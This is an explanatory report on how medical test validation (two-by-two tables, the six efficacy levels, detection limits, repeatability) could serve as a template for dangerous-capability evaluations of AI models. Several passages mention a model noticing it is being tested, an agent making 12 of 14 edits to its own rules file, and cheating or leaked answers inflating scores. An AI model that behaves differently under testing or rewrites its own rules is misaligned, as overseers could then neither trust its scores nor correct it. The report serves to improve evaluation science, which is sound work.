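# Staged validation of medical tests and biomarkers as a template for AI evaluations

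## Why compare an AI evaluation with a medical test?

An AI evaluation is a structured test used to judge what an AI system can do or tends to do. Many evaluations measure ordinary skills such as programming. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether the system could seriously help someone cause large-scale harm, such as a biological attack, or cause such harm itself. Medical researchers have long needed to know how far they can trust their tests, and they use staged validation to find out. They show that a test measures reliably, then that its results track the disease, then that patients fare better when doctors use it. A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can also accept a measurement for one stated use, so that nobody has to justify that use again each time.

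AI evaluations have no settled equivalent of the staged validation used for medical tests, although important decisions already depend on their results. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) observes that every major AI laboratory publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a new model, and that regulators have begun to treat them as the main empirical basis for oversight. Apollo Research's *We need a science of evals* points out that evaluations also underpin many Responsible Scaling Policies, the company rules that require stronger safeguards as capabilities rise. In the United States, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, it has added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

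A score alone doesn't show how far it can be trusted. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one class of flaw on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. Another team, Project Naptime, then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. The 5% score had greatly understated what the model could do. Good results can also mislead. *Calibrating alignment evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a 97% pass rate means much less if the evaluation catches 60% of faults than if it catches 99%. Medical researchers routinely measure the share of faults a test catches, but according to the post, AI evaluators do not.

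### A simple test and its vocabulary

Strep throat is a bacterial infection that doctors treat with antibiotics. In the rapid test for it, a nurse swabs the patient's throat, and a paper strip changes colour if it detects a substance from the surface of the bacterium. The infection is the *target condition*, meaning what the test should detect. To find out whether the strip works, researchers need a *reference standard*, the best available way of establishing whether the target condition is present. For strep this is usually a throat culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacterium from a swab over a day or two. Even the culture is fallible, because some people carry the bacterium harmlessly while a virus causes their sore throat.

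The researchers give both tests to the same patients and count the four possible combinations. Suppose that they test 200 people and that the culture finds strep in 50 (the figures are invented):

| | Culture finds strep | Culture finds no strep |
|---|---|---|
| Strip positive | 43 | 6 |
| Strip negative | 7 | 144 |

This is the *two-by-two table*. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the test flags, here 43 of 50, or 86%. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it clears, here 144 of 150, or 96%. The chance that a particular positive result is right depends on both figures and on how common strep is among the people who take the test.

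A *biomarker* is a measured characteristic that indicates a normal process, a disease or a response to treatment. Blood pressure and the bacterial substance on the swab are both biomarkers. An *assay* is the procedure that measures a biomarker. An excellent assay may still measure a biomarker that has little to do with the disease.

Three kinds of validity build on these terms. *Analytical validity* is how accurately and repeatably a test measures what its makers say it measures: whether the strip reacts to the substance at a given concentration, and whether a second strip would agree. *Clinical validity* is how well the result tracks the target condition in the people for whom doctors intend the test, and the two-by-two table is the usual evidence for it. *Clinical utility* is whether using the test leads to better outcomes than not using it. If doctors prescribed antibiotics whatever colour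 the strip turned, a perfectly accurate strep test would have no utility at all. For AI evaluations the corresponding term here is *decision utility*. (A well-known scheme from medical imaging divides the same path more finely, into six levels of efficacy.)

Each of these findings holds only for a particular *context of use*, a short statement of what the test is, and for which decision and under which conditions people may rely on it. In *Verification, Validation, and Clinical Reality*, Choma gives an example from Goldsack and colleagues' 2020 framework for wearable monitors. A device records the heart's electrical activity, and software looks for irregular rhythms in the recording. Analytical validation establishes that the software finds them. Clinical validation establishes that the device acceptably detects one specific disorder, atrial fibrillation, in adults, which is a narrower and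 more useful finding. It would not justify using the device in children.

### From patient to model

The table below is this report's own pairing of medical terms with their nearest counterparts in AI testing. The AI system is always the thing being tested. AI tools that diagnose patients are a separate subject.

| Medicine | AI evaluation | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | A model, or a single run of it | Loose |
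| Disease | Dangerous capability or harmful tendency | Loose |
| Reference standard | Intensive expert testing, or models with planted faults | Very loose |
| Assay | Evaluation: tasks, prompts, tools and scoring | Fairly close |
| Treatment decision | Decision to release, add safeguards or pause | Fairly close |

A dangerous capability comes in degrees, and how dangerous it is depends on who has access to the model and what protections surround it, so someone has to choose the threshold at which it counts as "present". Doctors also have to choose a threshold for high blood pressure, so this is a weaker objection to the comparison than it seems. Finding a reference standard is harder, because nobody can establish that a model is able to help with a biological attack by waiting for one. Evaluators can use imperfect substitutes, either a longer and more expensive test or a *planted-case model*,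 which researchers deliberately train to have a known fault.

The assay row fits better, with the reservation that an evaluation result depends heavily on *elicitation*, the effort that testers put into bringing out a model's full ability, as the GPT-4 Turbo case shows. Kaur makes this point formally: the rate at which an evaluation finds harmful outputs depends on the model and also on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model (the assumed attacker and method) and the way testers sample the outputs. A careless swab can miss strep too, so the difference is partly one of degree, but a model, unlike a bacterium, may notice that it is being tested. A doctor makes the treatment decision for one patient at a time, whereas a decision to release a model covers every later user at once.

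The term "patient" needs the most care because it can mean either a whole model or a single run. If the patient is the model, the question is whether it has the capability, and each entry in the two-by-two table is a model. A sensitivity of 90% then means that the evaluation flags 90% of the models that have the capability. Estimating that figure requires many models whose true state is known, and there are few frontier models. If the patient is a run, the question is whether its output was harmful, and each entry is an output. Developers can collect thousands of outputs and ask experts to label them. High sensitivity to harmful outputs does not establish high sensitivity to capable models. Even if an automated grader flags 99% of harmful answers, the evaluation will miss a model that can give such answers if the prompts never elicit one.

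Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone*, similarly sorts validity claims by whether they concern a single output, a whole model, a user or a product change. In Schultzberg's account, standard validation covers outputs and models, for example by checking an automated judge against human labels. It does not supply evidence about the effects of a product change, which the decision to ship depends on.

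There may be a third candidate for the patient. *Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) describes an AI agent with a file that set out the agent's rules and personality. Over 30 days the file changed 14 times, and the agent made 12 of the edits itself. The agent's weights, the numbers that training fixes, never changed. Testing the weights on the first day would have revealed rather little about the agent running on the thirtieth.

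### Published proposals to learn from medicine

Most people who look to medicine as a model for AI oversight compare AI models to drugs. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said in May 2026 that developers should release AI models once proven safe, "just like an FDA drug". Tech Jacks Solutions, a vendor's site that carried the remark, noted that no executive order had followed at that point and that nobody had defined "proven safe". The diagnostic analogy instead treats the model as the patient and the evaluation as the test whose quality is in doubt. The two analogies are compatible, but drug regulation is a precedent for who must approve a product and when, while the validation of diagnostic tests is one for deciding whether to believe the measurements behind the approval.

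*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest general statement of the comparison, drawing on medicine alongside cars, aircraft and the history of the thermometer. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues want evaluations that track real-world performance, measurements that researchers refine over time, and institutions that can pay for the work. Medicine supplies examples of the first and third. Clinical testing proceeds in stages, which limits the risk to vulnerable patients, and continues after approval through databases of side effects. One such database helped to reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and adjusted dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. Their example of an institution is Harvey Wiley's government team, which fed suspect chemicals to volunteers in multi-year experiments that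 they think needed a central agency.

Weidinger and colleagues also acknowledge that generative AI is different. Developers design these systems to be open-ended, which makes it hard to define what to measure. The same input can produce different outputs, and people may form long relationships with the systems. Weidinger and colleagues report that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations took account of how people interact with the system. They borrow the trial, the side-effect report and the regulator from medicine, but they do not use sensitivity, specificity or the staged validation of diagnostic tests in their argument.

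Policy proposals borrow similar ideas from drug regulation. The AI Now Institute (2024) stresses that the FDA's mandates forced an opaque industry to do research and document it. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) calls the monitoring of drugs after approval the closest parallel to tracking harms that AI causes slowly, over a user's development. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes as a warning that the United States did not require approval before drugs were sold until a 1937 medicine, sulfanilamide, had killed more than 100 people.

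Two recent papers make a more exact comparison by borrowing medicine's statistics. Kaur writes that early drug approvals treated the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety, and that after disasters such as thalidomide, regulators demanded trials large enough to support the claim. The same arithmetic applies when a model gives no harmful answers on a safety benchmark. If a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of prompts, testing it on 299 independent prompts keeps the chance of seeing no harm below 5%. The public benchmark AdvBench has 520 prompts, more than that minimum. Rarer harms require more prompts, and Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare catastrophic ones.

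Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, borrows the theory of *surrogate endpoints*. These are measurements, such as the size of a tumour, that stand in for an outcome like survival because they are quicker to observe. Trial statisticians learned that a biomarker can correlate with survival across patients and yet fail to predict whether a treatment that shifts the biomarker prolongs life. They therefore need a record of many trials in which the effect on the surrogate matched the effect on the outcome. Schultzberg asks for the same kind of record before a company ships product changes on evaluation scores alone, and derives a rule for deciding whether to release a change, reject it or run an A/B test, a randomised comparison on live users. When applied to 183 past experiments from the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of headline tests, the rule chose an A/B test every time because the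 evaluation predicted the outcome so weakly. The method needs observable outcomes, which an online business has in abundance, but A/B tests can't be used to study catastrophes.

Jeong's proposal comes closest to treating the model as a patient. It describes benchmarks as diagnostic tests, research on a model's internal workings as anatomy and physiology, and retraining as therapy, on the grounds that physicians also work on complex systems whose inner states they cannot see. Jeong acknowledges that three of the five layers in the diagnostic framework are still conceptual and that the part on treatment is entirely theoretical. *Calibrating alignment evals* also addresses how well a test detects a fault, but it draws on mutation testing rather than medicine. In mutation testing, programmers insert known bugs to see whether their tests catch them. The post proposes training models to have a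 fault, such as flattering the user, at strengths from 5% to 50%, and plotting how often an evaluation detects it. This would give the evaluation's sensitivity and detection threshold, which are also used to describe medical tests.

### The case for aviation or educational testing instead

Aviation is the main alternative to medicine as a model for regulators. Anthropic has proposed a testing regime in the style of the US Federal Aviation Administration, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) favors aviation's use of numerical limits, such as the requirement that critical flight-control software have a failure probability of no more than one in a billion per hour of operation. But the paper acknowledges that engineers can check such software systematically against defined requirements because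 it is deterministic, unlike a neural network's statistical inference. In that respect, an AI model is more like a patient than like flight-control software. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses both clinical research and aviation as models but calls both imperfect, because AI capability changes quickly and people disagree more about what an evaluation should measure than about a clinical endpoint or an airworthiness standard.

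That disagreement is the best argument for learning instead from psychometrics, the field of psychological and educational testing. Psychologists have spent a century measuring traits such as reasoning ability, which have no equivalent of a throat culture to check against. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) takes its kinds of validity from psychometrics and recommends that evaluators first decide whether their claim concerns a *criterion*, which they can observe directly, or a *construct*, an underlying trait that they can only infer. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies the same tradition to AI agents. It looks for evidence that a test covers the whole trait, that scores correlate with an external criterion, and that they agree with related measures and not with unrelated ones. By contrast, the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) finds that validity is not the primary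 concern in conventional AI benchmarking. Health care offers an example of the danger of neglecting it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) cites the use of spending on patients as a measure of their medical need, which is misleading when some people have worse access to care.

Psychometrics and medical testing overlap, since correlation with an external criterion is close to what doctors call clinical validity. AI evaluators who lack a reference standard will probably need psychometric methods. But psychometrics puts less weight than medicine does on whether a score improves anyone's decisions. Some psychometric theorists count the consequences of testing as part of validity, while medicine treats them as a separate question. Researchers sometimes settle that question with randomised trials that compare patients whose doctors had the test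 result with patients whose doctors did not.

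## What stages does a medical test pass through?

Analytical validity, clinical validity and clinical utility are a short version of a longer list that radiologists began to draw up in the 1970s, when American hospitals were buying computed tomography (CT) scanners and doctors argued about how to judge whether patients benefited. Fineberg wrote in a 1978 editorial that a diagnostic test is hard to evaluate because it is so remote from health (Lijmer, Leeflang and Bossuyt, 2009, *Proposals for a Phased Evaluation of Medical Tests*). A scan can help patients only through the decisions that follow it. The American College of Radiology had already set up a committee on the problem under Lee Lusted, and Fryback and Thornbury (1991) expanded the committee's ideas into six levels in *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging*.

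### The six levels

Level 1 is the technical quality of the images. In a typical study, engineers scan an object marked with lines of known spacing, record the finest lines the scanner can separate, and check that a second scan gives the same picture.

Level 2 is diagnostic accuracy. Researchers compare the doctors' readings of the images with a reference standard and fill in a two-by-two table, as in the strep example. The person who reads the image counts as part of the test, because two radiologists can read the same scan differently.

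Level 3 is the test's effect on the doctor's thinking. At the University of Michigan in 1972 and 1973, researchers studied doctors who had ordered a urogram, an X-ray of the urinary tract taken with a contrast dye. The doctors gave their diagnosis and their confidence in it before and after receiving the result. The researchers expressed the change as the logarithm of a *likelihood ratio*, the number by which a result multiplies the odds. For example, if a doctor put the chance of a kidney stone at 20% before the X-ray and 50% after it (invented figures), the odds rose from 1:4 to 1:1, so the likelihood ratio was 4.

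Level 4 is the test's effect on treatment. Researchers can ask doctors to write down a treatment plan before the scan and count how often they change it afterwards. The Michigan team also wanted to measure this, but the doctors balked at planning treatment for a patient with, say, blood in the urine before seeing the X-ray.

Level 5 is the outcome for patients, typically studied with a randomised trial. *Assessing the value of diagnostic tests* gives an example from early bladder cancer. Surgeons who examined the bladder with fluorescence as well as white light found and treated many more lesions at first diagnosis than surgeons who used white light alone. The cancer came back significantly less often in the patients examined with both.

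Level 6 is the test's cost and benefit to society. Economists typically estimate the cost to a health system of each extra year of life the test gains, including the cost of following up false alarms.

Fryback and Thornbury argued that efficacy at each level is necessary for efficacy at the levels above it, but does not guarantee it. A badly blurred image cannot support an accurate diagnosis, and a result that leaves the doctor's beliefs unchanged gives no reason to change the treatment. But an accurate scan may only confirm what a blood test already established. It may move the diagnosis from one disease to another when both have the same treatment, or it may lead to a new treatment that doesn't work.

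Failing at a low level therefore rules a test out, while passing only justifies further study. Radiologists nevertheless did most of their research at the low levels. Taylor and colleagues classified 200 studies from two radiology journals of 1988 and 1989 and found that most were early technical assessments. In *Clinical Efficacy of Diagnostic-Imaging*, Thornbury (1994) contrasted radiology's traditional goal of producing images of the highest technical quality with the larger system's goal of treating patients effectively.

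A test can be "necessary" without being the most accurate available. The rapid strep test misses some infections that a culture would catch, but it gives the doctor a result before the patient goes home.

### Schemes for genes, cancer markers and wearable sensors

The evaluation of genetic tests has to be divided differently, because a laboratory technician can read a gene correctly and still not know whether the person will fall ill. From 2000 to 2004, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ran a project to develop a scheme for these tests, called ACCE for analytic validity, clinical validity, clinical utility, and ethical, legal and social implications. *Introduction to ACCE* lists the scheme's 44 questions. Reviewers first answer seven that define the disorder and the setting, such as classic cystic fibrosis in prenatal screening, before they evaluate the test.

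In ACCE, analytic sensitivity is measured against the mutation and clinical sensitivity against the disorder. Reviewers also need to know the *penetrance*, the share of people with the mutation who develop the disorder. Under clinical utility, they ask whether an effective remedy exists, since testing may not be worthwhile without one. ACCE's ethical and legal questions, such as the risk of discrimination, have no counterpart in the six levels.

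ACCE has no separate stages for the doctor's thinking and the treatment plan. A training presentation on the ORISE website uses "clinical utility" to cover both whether testing changes medical practice, regardless of health outcomes, and whether it improves health. A test can change practice without improving health, so a claim that a genetic test has "clinical utility" is ambiguous unless the person making it says which they mean. The 44 questions also have no pass marks, so a reviewer who answers them all must still decide whether the answers are good enough.

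A marker used for cancer screening must also appear before the patient has symptoms. *Phases of Biomarker Development for Early Detection of Cancer* (Pepe, Etzioni and colleagues, 2001) proposed five phases of research. In phase 1, researchers compare tumours with healthy tissue to find possible markers. In phase 2, they develop a simple test, usually on blood or urine, and try it on people with and without cancer.

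In phase 3, researchers test stored samples from people who later developed cancer but were healthy when they gave the samples. Pepe and colleagues did this for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood. They set the threshold so that 5% of men without cancer tested positive. The test then flagged roughly 80% of cancers at the time of diagnosis, 60% two years earlier and 40% four years earlier. Phase 2 gives only a single figure, which would not have shown this decline.

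In phase 4, researchers screen people and follow up the positive results. Doctors cannot ethically take a biopsy from everyone who tests negative, so researchers don't know how many cancers the test missed and can't calculate its sensitivity. They can report only how many of the people who tested positive had cancer and how many did not. Phase 5 is a randomised trial that counts deaths. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall in deaths from the cancer, researchers must observe about 650 deaths, which takes a huge study because few people die of any one cancer in a given period.

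Unlike the six levels, the phases include the discovery of the marker, and the people studied become more like those who would take the test with each phase. The phases have no separate stage for the test's effect on the doctor's thinking, perhaps because a positive screening result usually leads straight to further tests. According to *Translation of proteomic biomarkers into FDA approved cancer diagnostics*, the US National Cancer Institute's Early Detection Research Network adopted the scheme.

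Pepe and colleagues also wanted researchers to agree on how good a marker must be before it moves to the next phase. In later work, Bossuyt, Feng and colleagues, in *Early-Phase Studies of Biomarkers*, derived such targets from the principle that a test should do more good than harm on average. In its simplest form, with *p* for the share of people who have the disease, the condition is:

*p* × sensitivity × benefit of finding a case > (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity) × harm of a false alarm

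If one person in 100 has the disease and finding a case is worth 20 false alarms, sensitivity must be about five times the false-positive rate, so a test that catches 80% of cases can flag at most about 16% of healthy people. The calculation assumes uniform costs and benefits, and Bossuyt and colleagues still want studies of the marker's actual effect on patients before anyone relies on it.

V3, the newest of these schemes, is for wearable devices whose software converts a sensor's signal into a health measure. Its three parts are verification, analytical validation and clinical validation. *Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)* (Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues, 2020) applies all three to a device that measures walking speed. For verification, engineers put the motion sensor on a shaking bench with a known acceleration and check its readings. For analytical validation,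 researchers compare the software's walking speeds with those from a clinical timing system. For clinical validation, they test whether walking speed predicts dementia in older patients.

The most useful addition in V3 is a set of rules for products that change. A manufacturer that alters the algorithm must repeat analytical validation, but it can use sensor data it has already recorded. It need not repeat verification if the hardware and its built-in software are the same. A new group of users may require new validation even if the device has not changed, since a step counter developed on college athletes will probably miscount the steps of someone with a gait disorder. When no reference standard exists for a new measure, Goldsack and colleagues think developers need more evidence of clinical validity and utility to make up for the weaker analytical evidence.

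Goldsack and colleagues consider clinical utility necessary but left it out of V3, along with usability. The Digital Medicine Society extended V3 to V3+ in 2024. *A Hierarchical Framework for Selecting Reference Measures for the Analytical Validation* describes V3+ as including usability.

| Stage | Six levels | ACCE | Five phases | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures reliably | Level 1 | Analytic validity | Part of phase 2 | Verification, analytical validation |
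| Tracks the condition | Level 2 | Clinical validity | Phases 2 to 4 | Clinical validation |
| Changes decisions | Levels 3 and 4 | Part of clinical utility | No separate phase | Outside the scheme |
| Improves outcomes | Level 5 | Part of clinical utility | Phase 5 | Outside the scheme |
| Is worth its cost to society | Level 6 | Part of clinical utility | Part of phase 5 | Outside the scheme |

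### Do the stages have to come in order?

These four schemes are a small sample. Lijmer and colleagues searched three literature databases and found 31 papers that proposed or adapted a staged scheme for medical tests. The papers contained 19 distinct schemes, published between 1978 and 2007. Each had four to seven elements, and most of the elements were the same: technical performance, accuracy, the doctor's thinking, treatment, patient outcome and effects on society. All but one included patient outcomes. Drug developers, by contrast, share a single sequence of phases, and Lijmer and colleagues suggest that tests have so many schemes because no strong regulator has imposed one.

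The argument for a fixed order is that researchers should not pay for a large trial, or expose volunteers to its risks, until cheaper studies have shown that the test might work. Lijmer and colleagues accept this argument for new markers, because a small study on selected patients can eliminate a bad candidate. They reject it for the six levels as a whole and point out that Fryback and Thornbury never proposed the levels as successive phases, although later writers often read them that way.

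Researchers skip levels for two main reasons. First, a trial that shows better health also shows that the images were good enough and that doctors acted on them, so a study at every level isn't always necessary. Second, some of the middle levels provide poor evidence. A study of doctors' thinking measures how doctors respond to a test, which may not reflect how much the test helps patients. Doctors may be wrong to ignore a result, or may confidently change a treatment without making the patient better off. These studies are most useful after a trial has failed, when researchers need to know whether the fault lay with the test or with how doctors used it.

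Requiring every test to pass an accuracy stage also causes problems. Doctors use many tests to predict how a disease will develop or to monitor treatment, and the reference standard for these tests is often unclear. New technology may also change faster than researchers can evaluate it. Lijmer and colleagues cite Hunink and Krestin, who observed that accuracy results often arrive too late to influence decisions and proposed that developers build, assess and introduce imaging technology at the same time. Lijmer and colleagues conclude that evaluation is most likely a repeating cycle, in which researchers go back to earlier studies whenever someone improves a test or finds a new use for it.

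Pepe and colleagues number their phases, but they wrote that the process is not necessarily linear, that a marker may skip a phase, and that findings in a late phase may send researchers back to an early one. In the first three phases, researchers work on specimens. From phase 4 onwards, people receive results and may have surgery because of them, so the case for following the order is strongest at the move from phase 3 to phase 4.

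Published research often skips stages without any argument for doing so. *Digital Health Technologies for Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias* sorted the evidence on such devices by the parts of V3. Clinical validation appeared in 69% of the evidence and analytical validation in 34%, while only three papers reported verification. Some of the gap may arise because manufacturers do most verification themselves and don't publish it, but they often keep the sensor data private too, so doctors still can't check that work.

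### When proof of accuracy is enough

Trials of tests are much harder to run than accuracy studies. Lijmer and colleagues note that usually only the few patients whose treatment changes benefit, so the samples must be large. If the test changes the treatment of one patient in ten, the average difference between the two groups is a tenth of the benefit to that patient, and the trial needs roughly 100 times as many people as it would if the test changed every patient's treatment. The researchers must also specify what doctors should do after each result, and doctors may not comply. Rodger, Ramsay and Fergusson, in *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials*, complain that researchers rarely run such trials and that patients and doctors assume tests are effective.

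Lord, Irwig and Simes (2006) described when a new test can be evaluated without a trial of its own. If the test finds the same cases as the existing one but is safer or gives fewer false alarms, accuracy studies are enough, as long as earlier trials have shown that treatment helps those patients. If the new test is more sensitive, it finds extra cases, and the earlier trials did not include people like them, so a new trial may be needed.

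Suppose an old scan finds blood clots in the lungs of 80 of every 100 patients who have them, and a new scan finds them in 95 (invented figures). Trials that used the old scan support giving blood thinners to the 80. The other 15 may have smaller clots that would have dissolved without treatment, and blood thinners can cause serious bleeding. Staub, Lord and colleagues give a real example in *Judging when improved test accuracy will lead to improved treatment outcomes*: CT scanning of the lung arteries, which picks up milder disease than the older lung scan. When a new test finds extra cases like these, doctors need a trial of treatment in those patients, unless they have good reason to think the patients have the same kind of disease or would respond to treatment in the same way.

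Lord, Irwig and Bossuyt (2009), in *Using the Principles of Randomized Controlled Trial Design to Guide Test Evaluation*, still regard a long-term trial of the test together with the treatment as the ideal. When no such evidence exists, decision-makers can assemble an indirect argument. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which run the US public insurance programme for older people, tell their advisory panels to ask first whether the test gives more accurate information. *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* sets out the evidence needed to treat a change in treatment as a stand-in for a better outcome. For a test that finds more cases, researchers need a study comparing its accuracy with that of existing tests, and evidence that treating the extra patients does more good than harm.

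### The six levels applied to one AI evaluation

In a laboratory-troubleshooting evaluation, testers describe biology experiments that went wrong and ask an AI model to find the fault. A developer may take a high score as a sign that the model could help someone to make a biological weapon, and so decide to add safeguards before release. The application of the six levels to this evaluation is original here and does not come from the medical literature. The evidence at each level would be as follows:

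1. Technical quality: the same model gets nearly the same score when testers repeat the evaluation or change the grader.
2. Accuracy: the score separates models that help novices to succeed in a real laboratory from models that do not.
3. Effect on thinking: the safety team's written estimate of the danger changes once they see the score.
4. Effect on safeguards: the developer chooses different safeguards from the ones it had planned before the test.
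5. Outcome: fewer people obtain dangerous help than if the developer had decided without the score.
6. Society: the harm prevented is worth the cost of the testing and of the safeguards, including refusals to legitimate biologists.

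## Does an AI evaluation give a reliable reading?

Technical quality, the lowest of the six levels, is close to what medical laboratories call analytical validity. Before a laboratory reports patients' results from a new assay, it has to find out how large the assay's errors are. According to *Verification of quantitative analytical methods in medical laboratories* (Abdel Ghafar and El-Masry, 2021), the manufacturer establishes how well the assay performs, and the laboratory checks that it performs as well on its own instruments. Both look for two kinds of error. Random error scatters repeated readings around an average, so averaging more readings reduces its effect. Systematic error, or bias, shifts the readings in one direction, and repetition doesn't remove it.

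The table lists the main properties that a laboratory has to check. The pairings with AI evaluation are original here.

| Property | What a laboratory shows | Counterpart in an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | A second reading of the same sample on the same instrument agrees | A second run with the same model, tasks and software gives nearly the same score |
| Reproducibility | Other laboratories get the same reading | Other organisations get the same score from the same model |
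| Trueness | The average reading matches a reference material of known value | The score matches a level of skill that testers know by other means |
| Measuring range | Readings rise in step with concentration between two stated limits | The tasks are neither too easy nor too hard for the model |
| Interference | Other substances in the blood don't change the reading | Leaked answers and cheating don't change the score |
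| Sample handling | Staff collect, transport and store the sample without spoiling it | Elicitation: prompts, tools and settings bring out the model's full ability |

### The lowest score that means anything

An assay can give a small reading even when the sample contains none of the substance, because every instrument produces some noise. Armbruster and Pry (2008), in *Limit of Blank, Limit of Detection and Limit of Quantitation*, explain how laboratories allow for this. They measure a blank sample many times, then a sample that contains a little of the substance, and calculate two limits:

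Limit of blank = mean of blanks + 1.645 × standard deviation of blanks

Limit of detection = limit of blank + 1.645 × standard deviation of the low-level sample

If readings follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie below the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations. A blank sample therefore exceeds the limit of blank only 5% of the time, and a sample at the limit of detection falls below the limit of blank only 5% of the time. The current standard is the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute's *Evaluation of Detection Capability for Clinical Laboratory Measurement Procedures*. Armbruster and Pry recommend that a manufacturer take about 60 readings for each limit, on at least two instruments and two batches of reagent, and that a laboratory confirm the result with about 20. Some manufacturers take more. *Development and preliminary evaluation toward a new tuberculosis treatment monitoring tool*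 reports, for a new assay, 120 readings of blank sputum over three days and 120 of low-level samples over five.

The same formulas work for an AI evaluation. In an invented example, testers have 50 computer-security tasks for an *agent*, a model that works through a task in many steps with software tools. The blank is an agent without the skill, perhaps an old model, that passes 4% of the tasks by luck. Its score on one run has a standard deviation of √(0.04 × 0.96 / 50), or 2.8 percentage points, so the limit of blank is 4% + 1.645 × 2.8%, or about 8.6%. A weak agent that passes 15% of such tasks has a standard deviation of 5.0 points, so the limit of detection is 8.6% + 1.645 × 5.0%, or about 17%.

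Suppose a new model passes five of 50 tasks, or 10%. This score is above the limit of blank and is some evidence of skill, because an agent without the skill would pass five or more tasks in only about 5% of runs. But a developer that ran 20 such suites on a model with none of the skills they test should expect about one score this high. The testers also can't say how skilled the model is, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 21%.

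The opposite error, missing a skill that the agent has, is more serious for safety decisions. An agent with a true pass rate of 15% on such tasks would score 8% or less in about 11% of runs, and a developer might then conclude that it had no skill. The suite can reliably detect skill only in agents with a true pass rate of about 17% or higher.

Laboratories also set a *limit of quantitation*, the lowest concentration at which errors are small enough to report a reading as a number. For some hormone tests, that has meant a standard deviation of no more than 20% of the reading. By that rule, one run of the 50-task suite gives a usable number only when the true pass rate is at least a third. The report would list a score of 10% as "detected, too low to quantify".

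Abdel Ghafar and El-Masry list another formula that laboratories use for the limit of detection, the mean of the blanks plus 3.3 standard deviations, which would give 13% here. That is too low for this suite, because a weak agent's scores vary more than a blank agent's. Armbruster and Pry quote an older criticism that a limit derived from blanks alone "defines only the ability to measure nothing". Adding tasks is a better way to lower the limit of detection. With 200 tasks, the limit of blank falls to 6.3% and the limit of detection to about 10%.

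The limit of blank also depends on the form of the questions. An agent that guesses on 50 four-option questions will average 25%, which puts the limit at 35%. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI changed the questions in ProtocolQA, a benchmark about laboratory procedures, from multiple choice to open-ended when it tested its o3 model. That made the benchmark harder and more realistic, and it should also have lowered the score an agent can get by guessing. Scores from the two versions are not comparable.

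### Repeating the measurement

To check repeatability, Abdel Ghafar and El-Masry have a laboratory measure the same control material three times a day for five days. Some of the most thorough public records of repeated runs in AI evaluation come from METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI agents work on their own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports each model's *time horizon*, the task length at which the model is expected to succeed in half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR runs a model six times on each of more than 200 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

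These runs show how much of a score is luck. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose a suite has 50 such tasks and the agent passes the mixed ones half the time. If testers rerun the suite, the score will vary with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. If they write 50 new tasks of the same kind, the standard deviation will be about 7 points, because the new tasks may happen to suit the agent better or worse.

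That difference affects confidence intervals. If testers run each of the 50 tasks six times and treat the 300 attempts as independent, they will calculate a standard error of 2.9 points. The standard error is 6.0 points once they account for the choice of tasks. Running each task once gives 7.1 points, which is only slightly worse, so testers gain more by writing new tasks than by repeating old ones. The wider interval is the right one for a claim about the model's skill, because the narrower one applies only to these 50 tasks.

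METR calculates its intervals in the wider way (METR, 2026). Its tasks come in about 80 families of similar problems, so it draws families at random, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits its model to each draw. This method is called a *hierarchical bootstrap*. METR's January 2026 estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. Even this wide interval leaves out errors that are the same in every draw, such as a poor prompt or a faulty grader.

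*Intermediate precision*, which falls between repeatability and reproducibility, is agreement within one laboratory when conditions such as the operator or the calibration change. METR (2026) tested something similar when it moved its evaluations from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It ran five models on the same tasks with both. The time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while that of GPT-4o fell from 9.2 to 6.0. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria, and METR thinks they were somewhat sensitive to the way the software prompted them. On a larger suite, three models had nearly the same time horizons under both systems.

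METR's comparison is reassuring about the software, but one organisation chose the tasks, ran both versions and reviewed the results. To test reproducibility, several organisations need to run the same evaluation on the same model, each with its own staff and tools. Medical laboratories do this routinely through proficiency testing, in which an outside body sends the same sample to many laboratories. Published examples for AI evaluations are hard to find. One obstacle is that a developer may have tested a private version of a model or used private tasks that nobody else can obtain, as McCaslin and colleagues point out.

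### Readings beyond the range

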